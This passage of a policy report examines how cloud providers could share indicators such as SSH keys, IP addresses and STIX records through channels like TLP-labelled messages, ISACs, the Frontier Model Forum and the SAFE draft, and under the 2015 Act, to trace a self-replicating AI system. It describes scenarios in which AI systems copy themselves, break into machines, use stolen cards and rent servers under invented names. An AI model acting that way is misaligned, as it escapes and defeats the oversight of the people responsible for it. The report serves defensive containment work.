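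A may want B's investigators to see an indicator but not share it further. For this, security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The current version dates from 2022.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual people who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
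| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organization who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Plain AMBER is a risky choice for a cloud provider. It lets a security firm warn the clients it protects, but B's clients include whoever rents the machines A is trying to find. If B asked a customer why A's key was on their machine, B might be warning the system or its operator. AMBER+STRICT rules this out. RED would be too narrow, because the analyst who opened the message couldn't give the key to the colleague who searches customer records.

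The labels work because recipients respect them, and an ISAC's membership agreement can make them binding. But they cover only who may see the information, not what B may do with it. FIRST's less familiar Information Exchange Policy covers use, and lets a sender permit only actions that nobody outside the recipient's organization would notice. With that policy, or a sentence in plain English, A could let B search its own records immediately but ask it not to suspend anything until the other providers were ready.

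### A machine-readable indicator

Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a standard format that lets software read indicators directly. If A typed its indicators into an email instead, someone at each provider would have to copy them into a search tool. The table shows the main parts of a STIX record for one of A's three IP addresses, with invented values.

| Field | Value | What it means |
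|---|---|---|
| type | indicator | The record describes something to look for |
| spec_version | 2.1 | The version of STIX |
| id | "indicator--" and a long random code | A uses the same code if it later corrects or withdraws the record |
| created_by_ref | A's identity code | Who made the record, which A can leave out |
| created, modified | 2026-11-23, 14:05 UTC | When A wrote the record and last changed it |
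| pattern | `[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.24']` | What to look for, here one IP address |
| pattern_type | stix | The language of the pattern |
| valid_from | 2026-11-23, 09:10 UTC | When the address began to point to the system |
| valid_until | 2026-11-24, 09:10 UTC | When A thinks the address will stop being useful |
| confidence | 85 | How sure A is, from 0 to 100 |
| object_marking_refs | The code for TLP:AMBER+STRICT | How far B may pass the record on |

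Much of the software that reads these records loads them into a firewall, which checks new traffic and drops an address when the period set by the two "valid" fields ends. B also needs to search past traffic. If B's software first read this record on November 25, it might discard the address as out of date, even though B's stored traffic records could still show which customer had contacted it. A can prevent this by writing the time of the contact into the pattern or by telling B to search its old records.

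STIX has standard ways to describe IP addresses, domain names, files, email addresses and user accounts, but none for payment cards or for SSH keys, A's most useful indicator. A could define an extension, but B's software would have to support it. Otherwise A could put the key in the description field, where a person can read it but software probably won't process it. A group of cloud providers could fix this quickly by agreeing on a format for keys, as long as they did it before an emergency.

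The companion standard, Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII), defines how to transfer the records. A hub runs a TAXII server with one or more collections and decides which members may read or add to each one. A's software adds its record over an encrypted web connection. B's software periodically requests everything added since it last connected.

The current version cannot push a record to members, so they receive it only when their software next connects. If B's software connects once an hour, a new record waits 30 minutes on average. By then, a model self-replicating at the pace of Air and colleagues' experiment would be more than halfway through its next copy. B could easily connect every minute, but someone would still have to review any match, so A should also phone B's duty officer.

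### The US government's automated service

The largest public test of this technology is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that began in 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs it. Companies and government agencies send indicators to CISA's server in STIX format. CISA removes personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, withholds the sender's name unless the sender agrees to share it, and sends the indicators to the other participants. Software does most of this, but some records may have to wait for a person to check them.

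The department's inspector general has reviewed the service about every two years. The early reviews found that many organizations had signed up to receive indicators but few sent any. In *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2022), the inspector general reported that participation and volume had grown, but that most indicators lacked the context a recipient needed to decide what to do. For example, a recipient who gets an IP address without a date or an explanation may not be able to tell whether it belongs to a criminal's server or a coffee shop.

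The next review, in September 2024, found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. Those figures imply that the average volume per participant fell by about 84%, so departures alone don't explain the drop. One large contributor had stopped sending indicators because of security concerns about the connection between its system and AIS. The inspector general also criticized CISA for having no plan to recruit and keep data contributors. A follow-up in 2025 found that volume had recovered in 2024, but mainly because of a few contributors.

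In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 11 methods that 14 federal agencies used to share threat information with companies that run critical infrastructure. It also found that the national cybersecurity strategy lacked measures of whether this sharing was effective.

A wants four or five companies to search their records quietly, so AIS would be a poor channel even if every cloud provider took part. A can't choose who receives an indicator, and a feed that reaches more than a hundred organizations is likely to leak eventually. CISA might also remove an account name or email address, and B couldn't easily ask an anonymous sender for more. AIS is better suited to indicators that many organizations should block, such as the address of a server that sends out malware.

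### What studies of threat feeds have found

In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared the coverage of commercial and public threat feeds, including 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes. Most of the feeds had little in common, even when they were advertised as covering the same type of threat. The researchers also found obvious mistakes. Some feeds listed addresses that nobody could have been using on the internet, and others listed addresses of content delivery networks, which serve huge numbers of ordinary websites.

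Paying for a feed doesn't seem to solve the problem of coverage. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial suppliers. For the 22 hacking groups that both suppliers tracked, only 2.5% to 4% of their indicators overlapped on average. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one supplier listed it about a month before the other.

The two suppliers were competitors who found the indicators separately and had no arrangement to tell each other, so the month's delay is evidence of what happens without sharing, not of how long sharing takes. Two skilled companies can study the same attacker for years and see almost entirely different parts of its equipment. Cloud providers searching separately for one AI system would probably do no better.

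Public feeds are slow too. Griffioen, Booij and Doerr (2020), in *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds*, followed 17 free feeds for 14 months and another seven for seven months. Most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them. They also found that blocking the listed IP addresses could cut off many innocent services, because many websites share an address.

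These feeds mostly list attackers that somebody has noticed from outside, while A would send indicators from machines it can examine directly. A's list should therefore be faster and more accurate than a typical feed, though direct access doesn't help with shared addresses.

A volunteer project from the COVID-19 pandemic shows how a quality check can remove the most useful entries. More than 4,000 people joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to share web domains that criminals were using in pandemic scams. In *Helping Hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues found that the coalition mostly collected entries from existing industry sources. Volunteers also submitted domains, but many never reached the list because the coalition checked each one automatically with VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security companies. Domains that were still unknown to those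 companies failed the check.

The check kept false entries low, but it also filled the list with threats that other companies already knew about. When the coalition added the domains, existing security systems already recognized 58.4% of them, but only 25.1% of those that were actually about COVID-19. The domains that matched the coalition's purpose were a small part of the list, but they were more likely to be new to those systems.

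A's SSH key would fail a check like this because no security company would have seen it. A hub for cloud providers would therefore need to accept an indicator based on A's own evidence. It could ask A how many unrelated customers share the indicator and let the receiving providers judge the rest.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement already connects the companies behind the three largest clouds. The six companies in the pilot are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has built legal and technical arrangements that protect members' trade secrets and keep the exchange within competition law, so A would not have to negotiate these during an emergency.

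Members can share information only if it falls into one of three categories:

- vulnerabilities and other flaws in frontier AI models (the most advanced ones), such as ways to get around a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to frontier models or manipulate them, with "cyber-threat indicators" among the examples
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, hacking and the ability of a model to act autonomously

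Whether a cloud abuse team could use the agreement probably depends on which model is running. If A's 12 machines run a copy of a private model stolen from OpenAI, that is unauthorized access to a frontier model, so A's keys and addresses seem to fit the second category well. If the machines run an open-weight model, nobody has gained unauthorized access to it. A could still tell the others that the model had learned to spread by itself, since autonomy belongs to the third category. But an SSH key is not a capability, so a cautious lawyer might refuse to share it under that category.

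The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The nine permitted uses include improving threat detection, building indicators and profiles of attackers, and strengthening systems that detect misuse. B could reasonably search for A's key under these. Incident response is also permitted, but the Forum describes it as preparing plans and countermeasures in advance. The other uses include safety research, model testing and internal policies. None of the nine explicitly covers suspending a customer. B could argue that it acted because its own investigation found a breach of its terms, as Lantern's members do, but it would be better to settle this before an incident.

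Another obstacle is who takes part. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the agreement brings together the teams that build technical solutions to AI risks, and the abuse teams that suspend cloud customers for fraud are separate. Google's named member is DeepMind, its AI laboratory, which may need permission to pass a rival's information to colleagues at Google Cloud. The Forum warns that information fails to arrive when nobody is assigned to receive it.

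The Frontier Model Forum calls the first year of sharing promising and reports that shared information led to safety and security improvements at member companies. It doesn't say how many exchanges took place or how long it took for information to be acted on after it was sent. It wants to add other AI developers and explore sharing with governments. It doesn't mention the smaller GPU clouds in its plans, though an AI system might prefer them if they check new customers less carefully.

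### The SAFE draft

The newest proposal is open to a much wider group. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organizations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on August 4, 2026. The alliance was then a week old, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Hugging Face had a particular interest because OpenAI's models had broken into its systems the month before.

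Under the draft, members would report an AI system that gets into someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* sets out the timetable:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell affected organizations | As soon as possible |
| Send a first confidential report to SAFE | Four business days |
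| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. Four business days would be too slow for A, because an IP address can go out of date within minutes. The duty to tell affected organizations is more promising, since it doesn't have to wait for the report to SAFE. If one of A's three addresses belongs to B, A would know to tell B. But A doesn't know which other providers are affected, so SAFE would have to warn all of its members at once to reach them.

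The draft mainly describes a company whose own AI agent has misbehaved. That company knows what the agent was supposed to do and can read its logs. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the software around an agent works like a flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. An AI system that nobody controls has no operator to file a report. A cloud provider only rents machines to it, and a system that pays for its machines and hasn't broken into anything might not count as a reportable incident.

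SAFE's rules on evidence would help A more. Members would have to keep prompts, records of the agent's actions, identities, permissions and credentials. A provider that followed them would still have the SSH key and account names when B asked for them, even if it had already shut down its machines. But it is unclear from the published accounts of the draft which details SAFE would pass on to rivals.

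SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others. Part of that system's appeal is that the US aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize pilots for accidental violations they report promptly. SAFE offers no such formal protection. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. They may be less willing after their first serious incident, when lawyers are involved.

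SAFE is still a proposal. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments from AI developers, cloud providers and others, and no final version seems to have appeared by late November. Amazon had joined the alliance by August and Microsoft was contributing testing tools, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had recently attacked other organizations, were not members when the draft came out, so they had no obligation to follow it.

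### Gold Eagle and the planned AI center

The US government opened an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July 2026, after a June executive order. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) manage it. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities, can take part voluntarily. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House declined to name the companies involved.

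Gold Eagle handles vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. AI models now find these faster than people can check and repair them. The clearinghouse collects reports, removes duplicates, confirms that the flaws are real and decides which to fix first. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) notes that this is separate from reporting an active incident, which companies should do through existing channels.

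A could therefore send Gold Eagle the flaw that its AI system uses to break into machines, but not the key or address that might lead to the system's other parts. Sending the flaw would still be worthwhile, because if the system spreads through one flaw in a popular program, repairing that program everywhere would slow it down. But the repair wouldn't affect copies already running or copies on machines the system had rented.

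Even vulnerability reports may not be handled quickly. Gold Eagle first took in reports through VINCE, a platform run by a center at Carnegie Mellon University. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the center didn't have enough analysts for a program of this size. According to the article, reports could wait weeks or months without more funding. Moussouris also called a central store of unrepaired flaws "a juicy target for adversaries". A hub that held live indicators from every cloud would be a similar target.

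CISA then replaced VINCE with its own system, VINCE-NT, on September 17 (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). At the end of October, a CISA official said that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort them as they arrive (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*). The government does not seem to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has repaired or how long a repair takes.

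Companies also worry about who will read what they send. In American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, said the biggest risk was sharing information about highly sensitive flaws without knowing who would get access. The program relies on the legal protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which Congress has extended only into early December 2026, as Federal News Network reports.

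An ISAC for the AI industry would be closer to what A needs, but it doesn't seem to exist yet. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for one to share information about AI security threats across critical industries. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies, with no timetable, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't feel it needed to build a separate group later. By August the industry had proposed SAFE.

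CISA has an older program, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, for planning and sharing information with large technology companies. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft were among its first partners in 2021. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook for the program on sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including what the agency would do with a report. On paper, this comes close to a channel for A, because the big cloud providers are partners, the playbook covers AI incidents and CISA is responsible for responding.

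It's less clear that CISA could act quickly in late 2026. The agency has lost many staff, and *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reports that it had been absent from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force. The task force met on November 12 and discussed how to encourage critical industries to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (EconoTimes, 2026). Reports to the government would not by themselves warn B.

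The Department of Homeland Security has also started a council, ANCHOR-CI, for discussions between government and companies that run critical infrastructure. It replaces one that protected participants from liability. The new charter omits that protection, as Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out, so executives may be less open in its meetings.

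### Choosing a channel

A will probably need more than one channel. If an IP address belongs to B, A should report it directly to B. Public registers list an abuse contact for almost every block of IP addresses, but those mailboxes receive so many automated complaints that a message from A could sit unread for days. A phone number for an investigator at B would be more useful than any of the exchanges above. Investigators often get such numbers by meeting at an ISAC or in a group like Lantern's.

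A has to send the SSH key to every provider that might host part of the system. It could do this through an ISAC that most of the large clouds belong to, marking the message AMBER+STRICT and addressing it to the teams that investigate customers. If the system runs a stolen frontier model, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement looks like a better choice for the companies it covers. Neither channel would reach all the smaller providers, so A would have to contact the rest one by one.

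A should keep the card record and other customer details out of any group message, and compare them with B only after another match.

The speeds in the table are partly estimates, because none of these channels publishes the time from one company's message to another company's search.

| Channel | Members | What it carries | Speed | May a customer identifier pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | Any two providers | Whatever both can lawfully share | Minutes between people who know each other, days through an abuse mailbox | Yes, if A's lawyers agree |
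| Sector ISAC | Companies in one sector | Indicators, warnings and advice | Probably minutes to hours | Depends on the center's rules, and unwise in a message to all members |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | 135 participants in 2022 | Indicators in STIX format | Probably minutes, longer if a person has to check the record | Only if directly related to the threat |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | CISA and partner companies, including the three largest clouds | AI incidents and vulnerabilities, among other threats | Unknown, and CISA is short of staff | Possibly, but companies should settle this with CISA first |
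| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six AI companies in the pilot | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities of frontier models | Not published | Perhaps for a stolen frontier model, doubtful for an open-weight one |
| SAFE | None yet; the alliance behind it has more than 120 organizations | Reports of AI incidents and near misses | First report within four business days, affected organizations sooner | Members would have to keep identifiers, but sharing them is unsettled |
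| Gold Eagle | US agencies and companies that the White House has not named | Software vulnerabilities | Not published | It has no use for one |
| AI-ISAC | None yet | Threats to AI security, if it opens | Unknown | Undecided |

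## The US law that protects sharing of threat indicators

Before A sends anything to a competitor, its lawyers will want to know whether a customer could sue over it and whether a regulator could treat the exchange as collusion. In the United States, the 2015 Act protects A on both counts only if the information is a "cyber threat indicator" and the Act is in force when A shares it, and in December 2026 A can't assume that either condition holds.

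Congress passed the Act to encourage companies to share evidence of hacking with the government and one another. Taking part is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) points out that the Act does not specifically address artificial intelligence. A's lawyers would therefore have to apply words written with human hackers in mind.

### What counts as an indicator

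Most of the Act depends on three terms, which Congress defines in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024):

- A **cybersecurity threat** is an action, carried out on a computer system or by means of one, that "may result in an unauthorized effort" to make a system or its data less secure, block access to them, expose them or tamper with them. The term leaves out anything the First Amendment protects, and any action that does no more than break a consumer's terms of service or license.
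- A **cyber threat indicator** is information needed to describe or identify something on a fixed list. The list includes security flaws, ways of exploiting them or getting past a security control, malicious command and control, and the harm an incident causes. It ends with "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", but only if no other law prohibits disclosing it.
- A **cybersecurity purpose** is the purpose of protecting a system or its data from a threat or a security flaw.

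The condition on the last item in the list could affect A's best indicator, the SSH key. "Malicious cyber command and control" means a method of identifying, entering or using a system remotely without authorization. The key fits that definition if the AI system uses it to control machines it has hacked. If the key only opens machines that the system has rented, A would probably have to classify it as an "other attribute" of a threat, and any law against disclosing customer records would still apply.

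### Permission to share and to search

A company may share an indicator with any other company, or receive one, for a cybersecurity purpose. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* permits this "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides other laws that would forbid the exchange. The Act also overrides state laws that restrict what it authorizes.

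The Act similarly permits B to monitor its own systems, including the data stored on them. This clearly covers searching its account and traffic records. It is less clear whether it covers the inside of a rented virtual machine, because the Act does not specify whether that machine is B's system or the customer's. If it is the customer's, B needs the customer's written consent. B may already have this consent in its contract, and would not want to ask for it during an investigation.

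A company that receives an indicator must obey any lawful restriction the sender puts on sharing or using it. A Traffic Light Protocol label therefore seems to have some legal force under the Act, even between companies that have never signed an agreement. Both companies must also protect the indicators from unauthorized access.

A provider may not rely on the Act to share threat indicators with a "foreign power", which the U.S. Code excludes from the definition of a private entity. A private cloud company in another country is not excluded just because it is foreign, but one that a foreign government directs and controls probably is.

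### The duty to remove personal information

Before sending an indicator, A must check it for personal information that is not directly related to the threat, and remove any of it that A knows identifies a specific person. A can do this by hand or with software.

This is much narrower than a ban on sharing personal information. The email address that opened the account for the 12 machines probably relates directly to the threat, so A could leave it in. If A has concluded that the payment card was stolen, the cardholder's name and home address would not help B find the system, so A should remove them. An SSH public key often ends with a comment, such as a username and computer name, which A can delete without affecting the match.

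A also has to remove only what it *knows* to be personal when it shares the indicators. It does not have to check whether any of its three IP addresses belongs to someone's home. This helps A act quickly but gives the person at that address less protection.

According to the Congressional Research Service, recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act. This is only mildly reassuring, because inspectors general oversee federal agencies and would not normally see what one company sends directly to another.

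### Protection from lawsuits

Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator, or for monitoring its own systems, if the company followed the Act. Extra conditions apply to indicators that go to the federal government, but A and B don't have to involve the government to get the protection.

The Act's section on liability mentions only monitoring, sharing and receiving, not suspending a customer, although the Congressional Research Service includes "implementing protective actions" in its summary of what the Act shields from liability. If B suspended an innocent software company because its accounts matched A's indicators, the company could not sue over the exchange of indicators, but this section would not stop it from suing over the suspension.

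A's contracts could also restrict sharing. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act does not amend or replace any contract or terms of service. Suppose A promised a customer never to disclose account details to another company. The customer could argue that the promise still binds A, and A could reply that courts have to dismiss any lawsuit over sharing that follows the Act. Both arguments have some basis in the text. A can avoid the dispute by reserving the right in its standard terms to share threat information.

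The liability section also does not expressly protect a company that reasonably but wrongly believes it is sending an indicator, though the company keeps any other legal defenses it has.

Under the Act, receiving an indicator does not oblige B to warn anyone or do anything else. Without this rule, some companies might refuse to receive indicators for fear of being blamed later for not acting. But the rule also lets B leave A's message unread for a week without breaking the Act.

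### The antitrust exemption

Competitors may exchange indicators, and help each other investigate or stop a threat, without violating federal antitrust law or state antitrust laws consistent with it. The law's term for this help, "assistance", is broad and should cover a phone call in which A's investigator explains to B's what the machines were doing. The exemption applies only if the exchange is meant to help prevent, investigate or limit the effects of a threat.

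The Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing a market between competitors, monopolizing, boycotting, or exchanging prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans. Three of these could come up in A's search.

The registration details of one suspicious account barely amount to a customer list, but the details of 10,000 accounts that happen to run the same container image would look a lot like one. Private set intersection is a stranger case because B would send A scrambled versions of all its records. A can't read them, so B has a good argument that it has not handed over a customer list. It would still be sensible to ask a lawyer about this before an emergency.

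Lantern's financial members found signals more useful when they included the date and amount of a transaction. Sharing the amount with a rival cloud provider could reveal the price a customer pays. Provider A could send the amount to a payment company instead.

**Boycotts.** The exemption covers exchanging information but not jointly deciding whom to serve. It's hard to call it a boycott when each provider investigates a match and decides for itself whether to suspend the customer. A customer who loses service everywhere has a much better case if the providers agreed beforehand to refuse anyone that one of them named.

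### Three systems under the same definitions

The Act applies most easily to a system that **broke into other people's accounts**. Entering computers without authorization, as the models in Air and colleagues' experiment did, is plainly a cybersecurity threat. The flaw the system used, the addresses used to control the hacked machines and the key left on them all help to describe or identify the attack. A wants to find the rest of the system before it breaks into anything else, which is a cybersecurity purpose. This is true even if B has not been attacked yet, since the purpose can be to protect anybody's system.

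A system that **pays with stolen cards** is a harder case. A could argue that it agreed to rent machines to the cardholder, not to a thief, so the thief's use of them is unauthorized. If the system also got past an identity check, A could add that the system defeated a security control. The best reply is that this is ordinary payment fraud, because the machines worked as they should, nobody entered them without an account, and A lost money but its computers stayed secure. The Act defines a security control as something that protects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a card check mainly protects revenue.

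A's argument seems slightly stronger, especially if the system used a fake identity as well as a stolen card. The definition of malicious command and control includes unauthorized "use" of a system, and a thief hardly seems to be an authorized user. But a court could easily disagree. The Act does not limit companies' existing freedom to report suspected crimes to each other, so A may be able to warn B about the fraud even without the Act's protection.

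A system that pays its bills and attacks nobody may fall outside the Act, even if nobody controls it and it copies itself to new providers whenever it can afford to. Such a system might earn money by writing software under an invented name and rent machines with a valid card.

The best argument for including it is that Congress wrote "may result in", which does not require an attack to have happened. A self-copying AI system that nobody controls might start breaking into computers when its money runs out, and tested models can break into computers in easy conditions. On this view, waiting for a victim would defeat the purpose of a law about preventing attacks.

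On the other hand, Congress defined a threat as an *action*, and the system has not yet taken one that threatens anybody's computers. It has rented machines, copied files and run a program, as other customers do. If the possibility of a future attack were enough, A could call almost any capable AI agent a threat and send its owner's details to competitors. Congress also excluded actions that merely break consumer terms of service, which suggests that it did not want companies to use the Act to enforce contracts. The exclusion may not cover a business agreement for GPU machines, but breaching such an agreement is not in itself an attack.

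The narrower reading fits the text better, because a program's potential to do harm is not an action and the broad reading would leave the definition with hardly any limit. A's position would quickly improve if it found working attack code on the machines' disks or records of the machines probing other networks, since either would point to an actual threat. Stolen model weights would also point to one, because taking them compromised the developer's system, and A's indicators would help show where the stolen data went.

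If the system falls outside the Act, sharing its indicators may still be legal, but A loses the Act's override of other laws, protection from lawsuits and antitrust exemption. Ordinary privacy and competition law would then apply, so A's lawyer would need longer to clear the same SSH key. A system that behaves well is therefore probably the hardest kind to trace quickly, and A may not know which kind it has until its investigators have spent hours examining the disks.

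### Two lapses in five months

The Act originally had a ten-year term. Since that term ended, Congress has extended the Act for short periods (Hunton, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*). Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) describes the February 3 renewal, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) covers the latest extension.

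| Period | In force? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | Yes | Original term |
| October 1 to mid-November 2025 | No | Congress had not renewed it |
| Mid-November 2025 to January 30, 2026 | Yes | Stopgap funding law |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | No, until the president signed the renewal | The extension ran out |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | Yes | Spending law |
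| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | Yes | Stopgap funding law |

If the Act expires, it still protects actions that companies took under it before then, and information they obtained that way. If A sent its key to B on December 10 and the Act expired after December 11, A's message would stay protected. But tracing may take several passes, and if B found a new key on December 13 and sent it to C, the Act would not protect that message.

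It's less clear whether the law protects companies that shared during a lapse. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1510* (2026), a copy of the text after the February renewal, gives a single period from December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2026 and doesn't mention the lapses. A company that shared an indicator in October 2025 could argue that this wording protects it retroactively. A court might accept that argument, but the company's lawyers could not have counted on Congress to write this wording when the company shared the indicator.

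### What companies did during the lapses

There is very little evidence of how either lapse affected sharing. No published data seem to compare the number of indicators companies shared during either lapse with the number before it, and the second lapse was probably too short to show much anyway.

Most of the evidence people cite for the Act's effect on sharing is prediction. The Congressional Research Service wrote that without the Act companies "may be less willing" to share, and that private exchanges and the market for some security services "may collapse". It updated its analysis in mid-November 2025, just after the Act had lapsed for about six weeks, but gave no example of a company that had stopped sharing. In November 2026, 35 business associations told congressional leaders that the speed of sharing depends on the Act's legal certainty, according to MeriTalk. The associations may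 well be right, but their members benefit from the Act's protection and are also in the best position to publish numbers on sharing.

Other evidence suggests that the Act is neither enough to make companies share nor always necessary. Sharing through the government's automated service collapsed between 2020 and 2022, while the Act was fully in force. Lantern's members shared far more signals in 2025 than the year before, even though signals about child abuse mostly fall outside the Act's definitions. But Lantern's members have all signed a legal agreement with one another. Companies without such an agreement need the Act much more, particularly if they must decide within an hour.

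A lapse might therefore most affect how long it takes to clear an unusual request, which a monthly count of indicators would not measure. Cloud providers could prepare by specifying in their own agreement what each may send while the Act is not in force.

### Section 1706 and Senator Paul's objection

The House of Representatives has voted to extend the Act through 2035, in Section 1706 of its annual defense policy bill. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, 2026, according to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. The narrow margin is weak evidence of how much support the renewal has, because the vote was on the whole $1.15 trillion bill, which placed no curbs on the president's use of military force, according to The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*.

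Section 1706 would also add definitions of artificial intelligence and critical infrastructure, update the government's procedures for sharing, and address the use of AI strictly for cybersecurity. The government would have to remain able to share indicators in real time and to offer technical help to organizations that use them.

A definition of AI would not by itself help A with the system that pays its bills, because A's difficulty is with the meaning of "cybersecurity threat". MeriTalk's account of section 1706 mentions no change to that meaning. A September 2025 forerunner of the renewal, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), borrowed its definition of AI from a 2020 law on AI research, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives".

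Congress could fix this directly, for example by extending the law's definitions to cover programs that copy themselves to new machines and have no responsible operator. It would have to word the change carefully, because plenty of ordinary cloud software starts new copies of itself when demand rises, and a loose definition would let rivals exchange details about the companies that run it.

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, has been the main obstacle in the Senate. He chairs the committee responsible for the Act and insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul has accused the agency CISA of helping to censor Americans online. The Act's definition of a threat already excludes actions protected by the First Amendment, but that exclusion does not restrict the agency's other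 work. His objection has little to do with one cloud provider sending another an SSH key, but the same law covers both sharing with the government and sharing between companies, so a dispute about the government can leave the companies without protection.

Supporters have previously tried to use the defense bill to get around Paul's committee. In 2025, Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed a ten-year renewal as an amendment. Friedman (2025) reports in *Senate passes fiscal 2026 NDAA without reauthorization of major info-sharing law* that the Senate passed its defense bill that October without the amendment. The final compromise between the two chambers also left it out, according to Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*.

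The Senate's version of this year's bill also failed to advance on July 14, when senators voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to the president's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's total cost, not to the Act. Negotiators were still working on a compromise in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

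As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed the defense bill or any extension beyond December 11. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that the White House has sent Congress a list of requests for another stopgap funding bill. The last stopgap extended the Act, so the next one could too.

If the current Congress ends without passing a long-term renewal, supporters will have to introduce a new bill in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Paul would lose his chairmanship, which might make a renewal easier to pass, but he could still slow it down on the Senate floor.

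## Privacy and competition rules outside the 2015 Act

If the 2015 Act lapses or doesn't cover the system, provider A has to follow ordinary privacy and competition law. Even when the Act applies, it can't override European law. Ordinary law allows more sharing than many companies assume. Provider A can usually send a rival a key or an address, but it needs to be more careful with anything it copied from a customer's disk and with any agreement about what the providers will do after a match.

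### Contents and records under US law

The main federal privacy law for cloud providers is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It limits what a company that sells communication, storage or computing services to the public may disclose without a court order or similar demand. Section 2702 (FindLaw, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*) sets separate rules for the contents of communications and for customer records.

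Contents are information about the substance or meaning of a communication. On a cloud, they can include the files a customer uploads for storage or processing. Records are other information about a customer, such as a name, payment method or sign-in times. The table leaves out a few special cases, such as reports of child abuse to NCMEC.

| | May A give it to a rival company? | May A give it to a US government agency? |
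|---|---|---|
| Contents | Only with consent, or as necessary to run the service or protect A's own rights or property | On the same grounds, or in an emergency that could kill or seriously injure somebody |
| Records | Yes | Only with consent, as necessary to run the service or protect A's own rights or property, or in the same kind of emergency |

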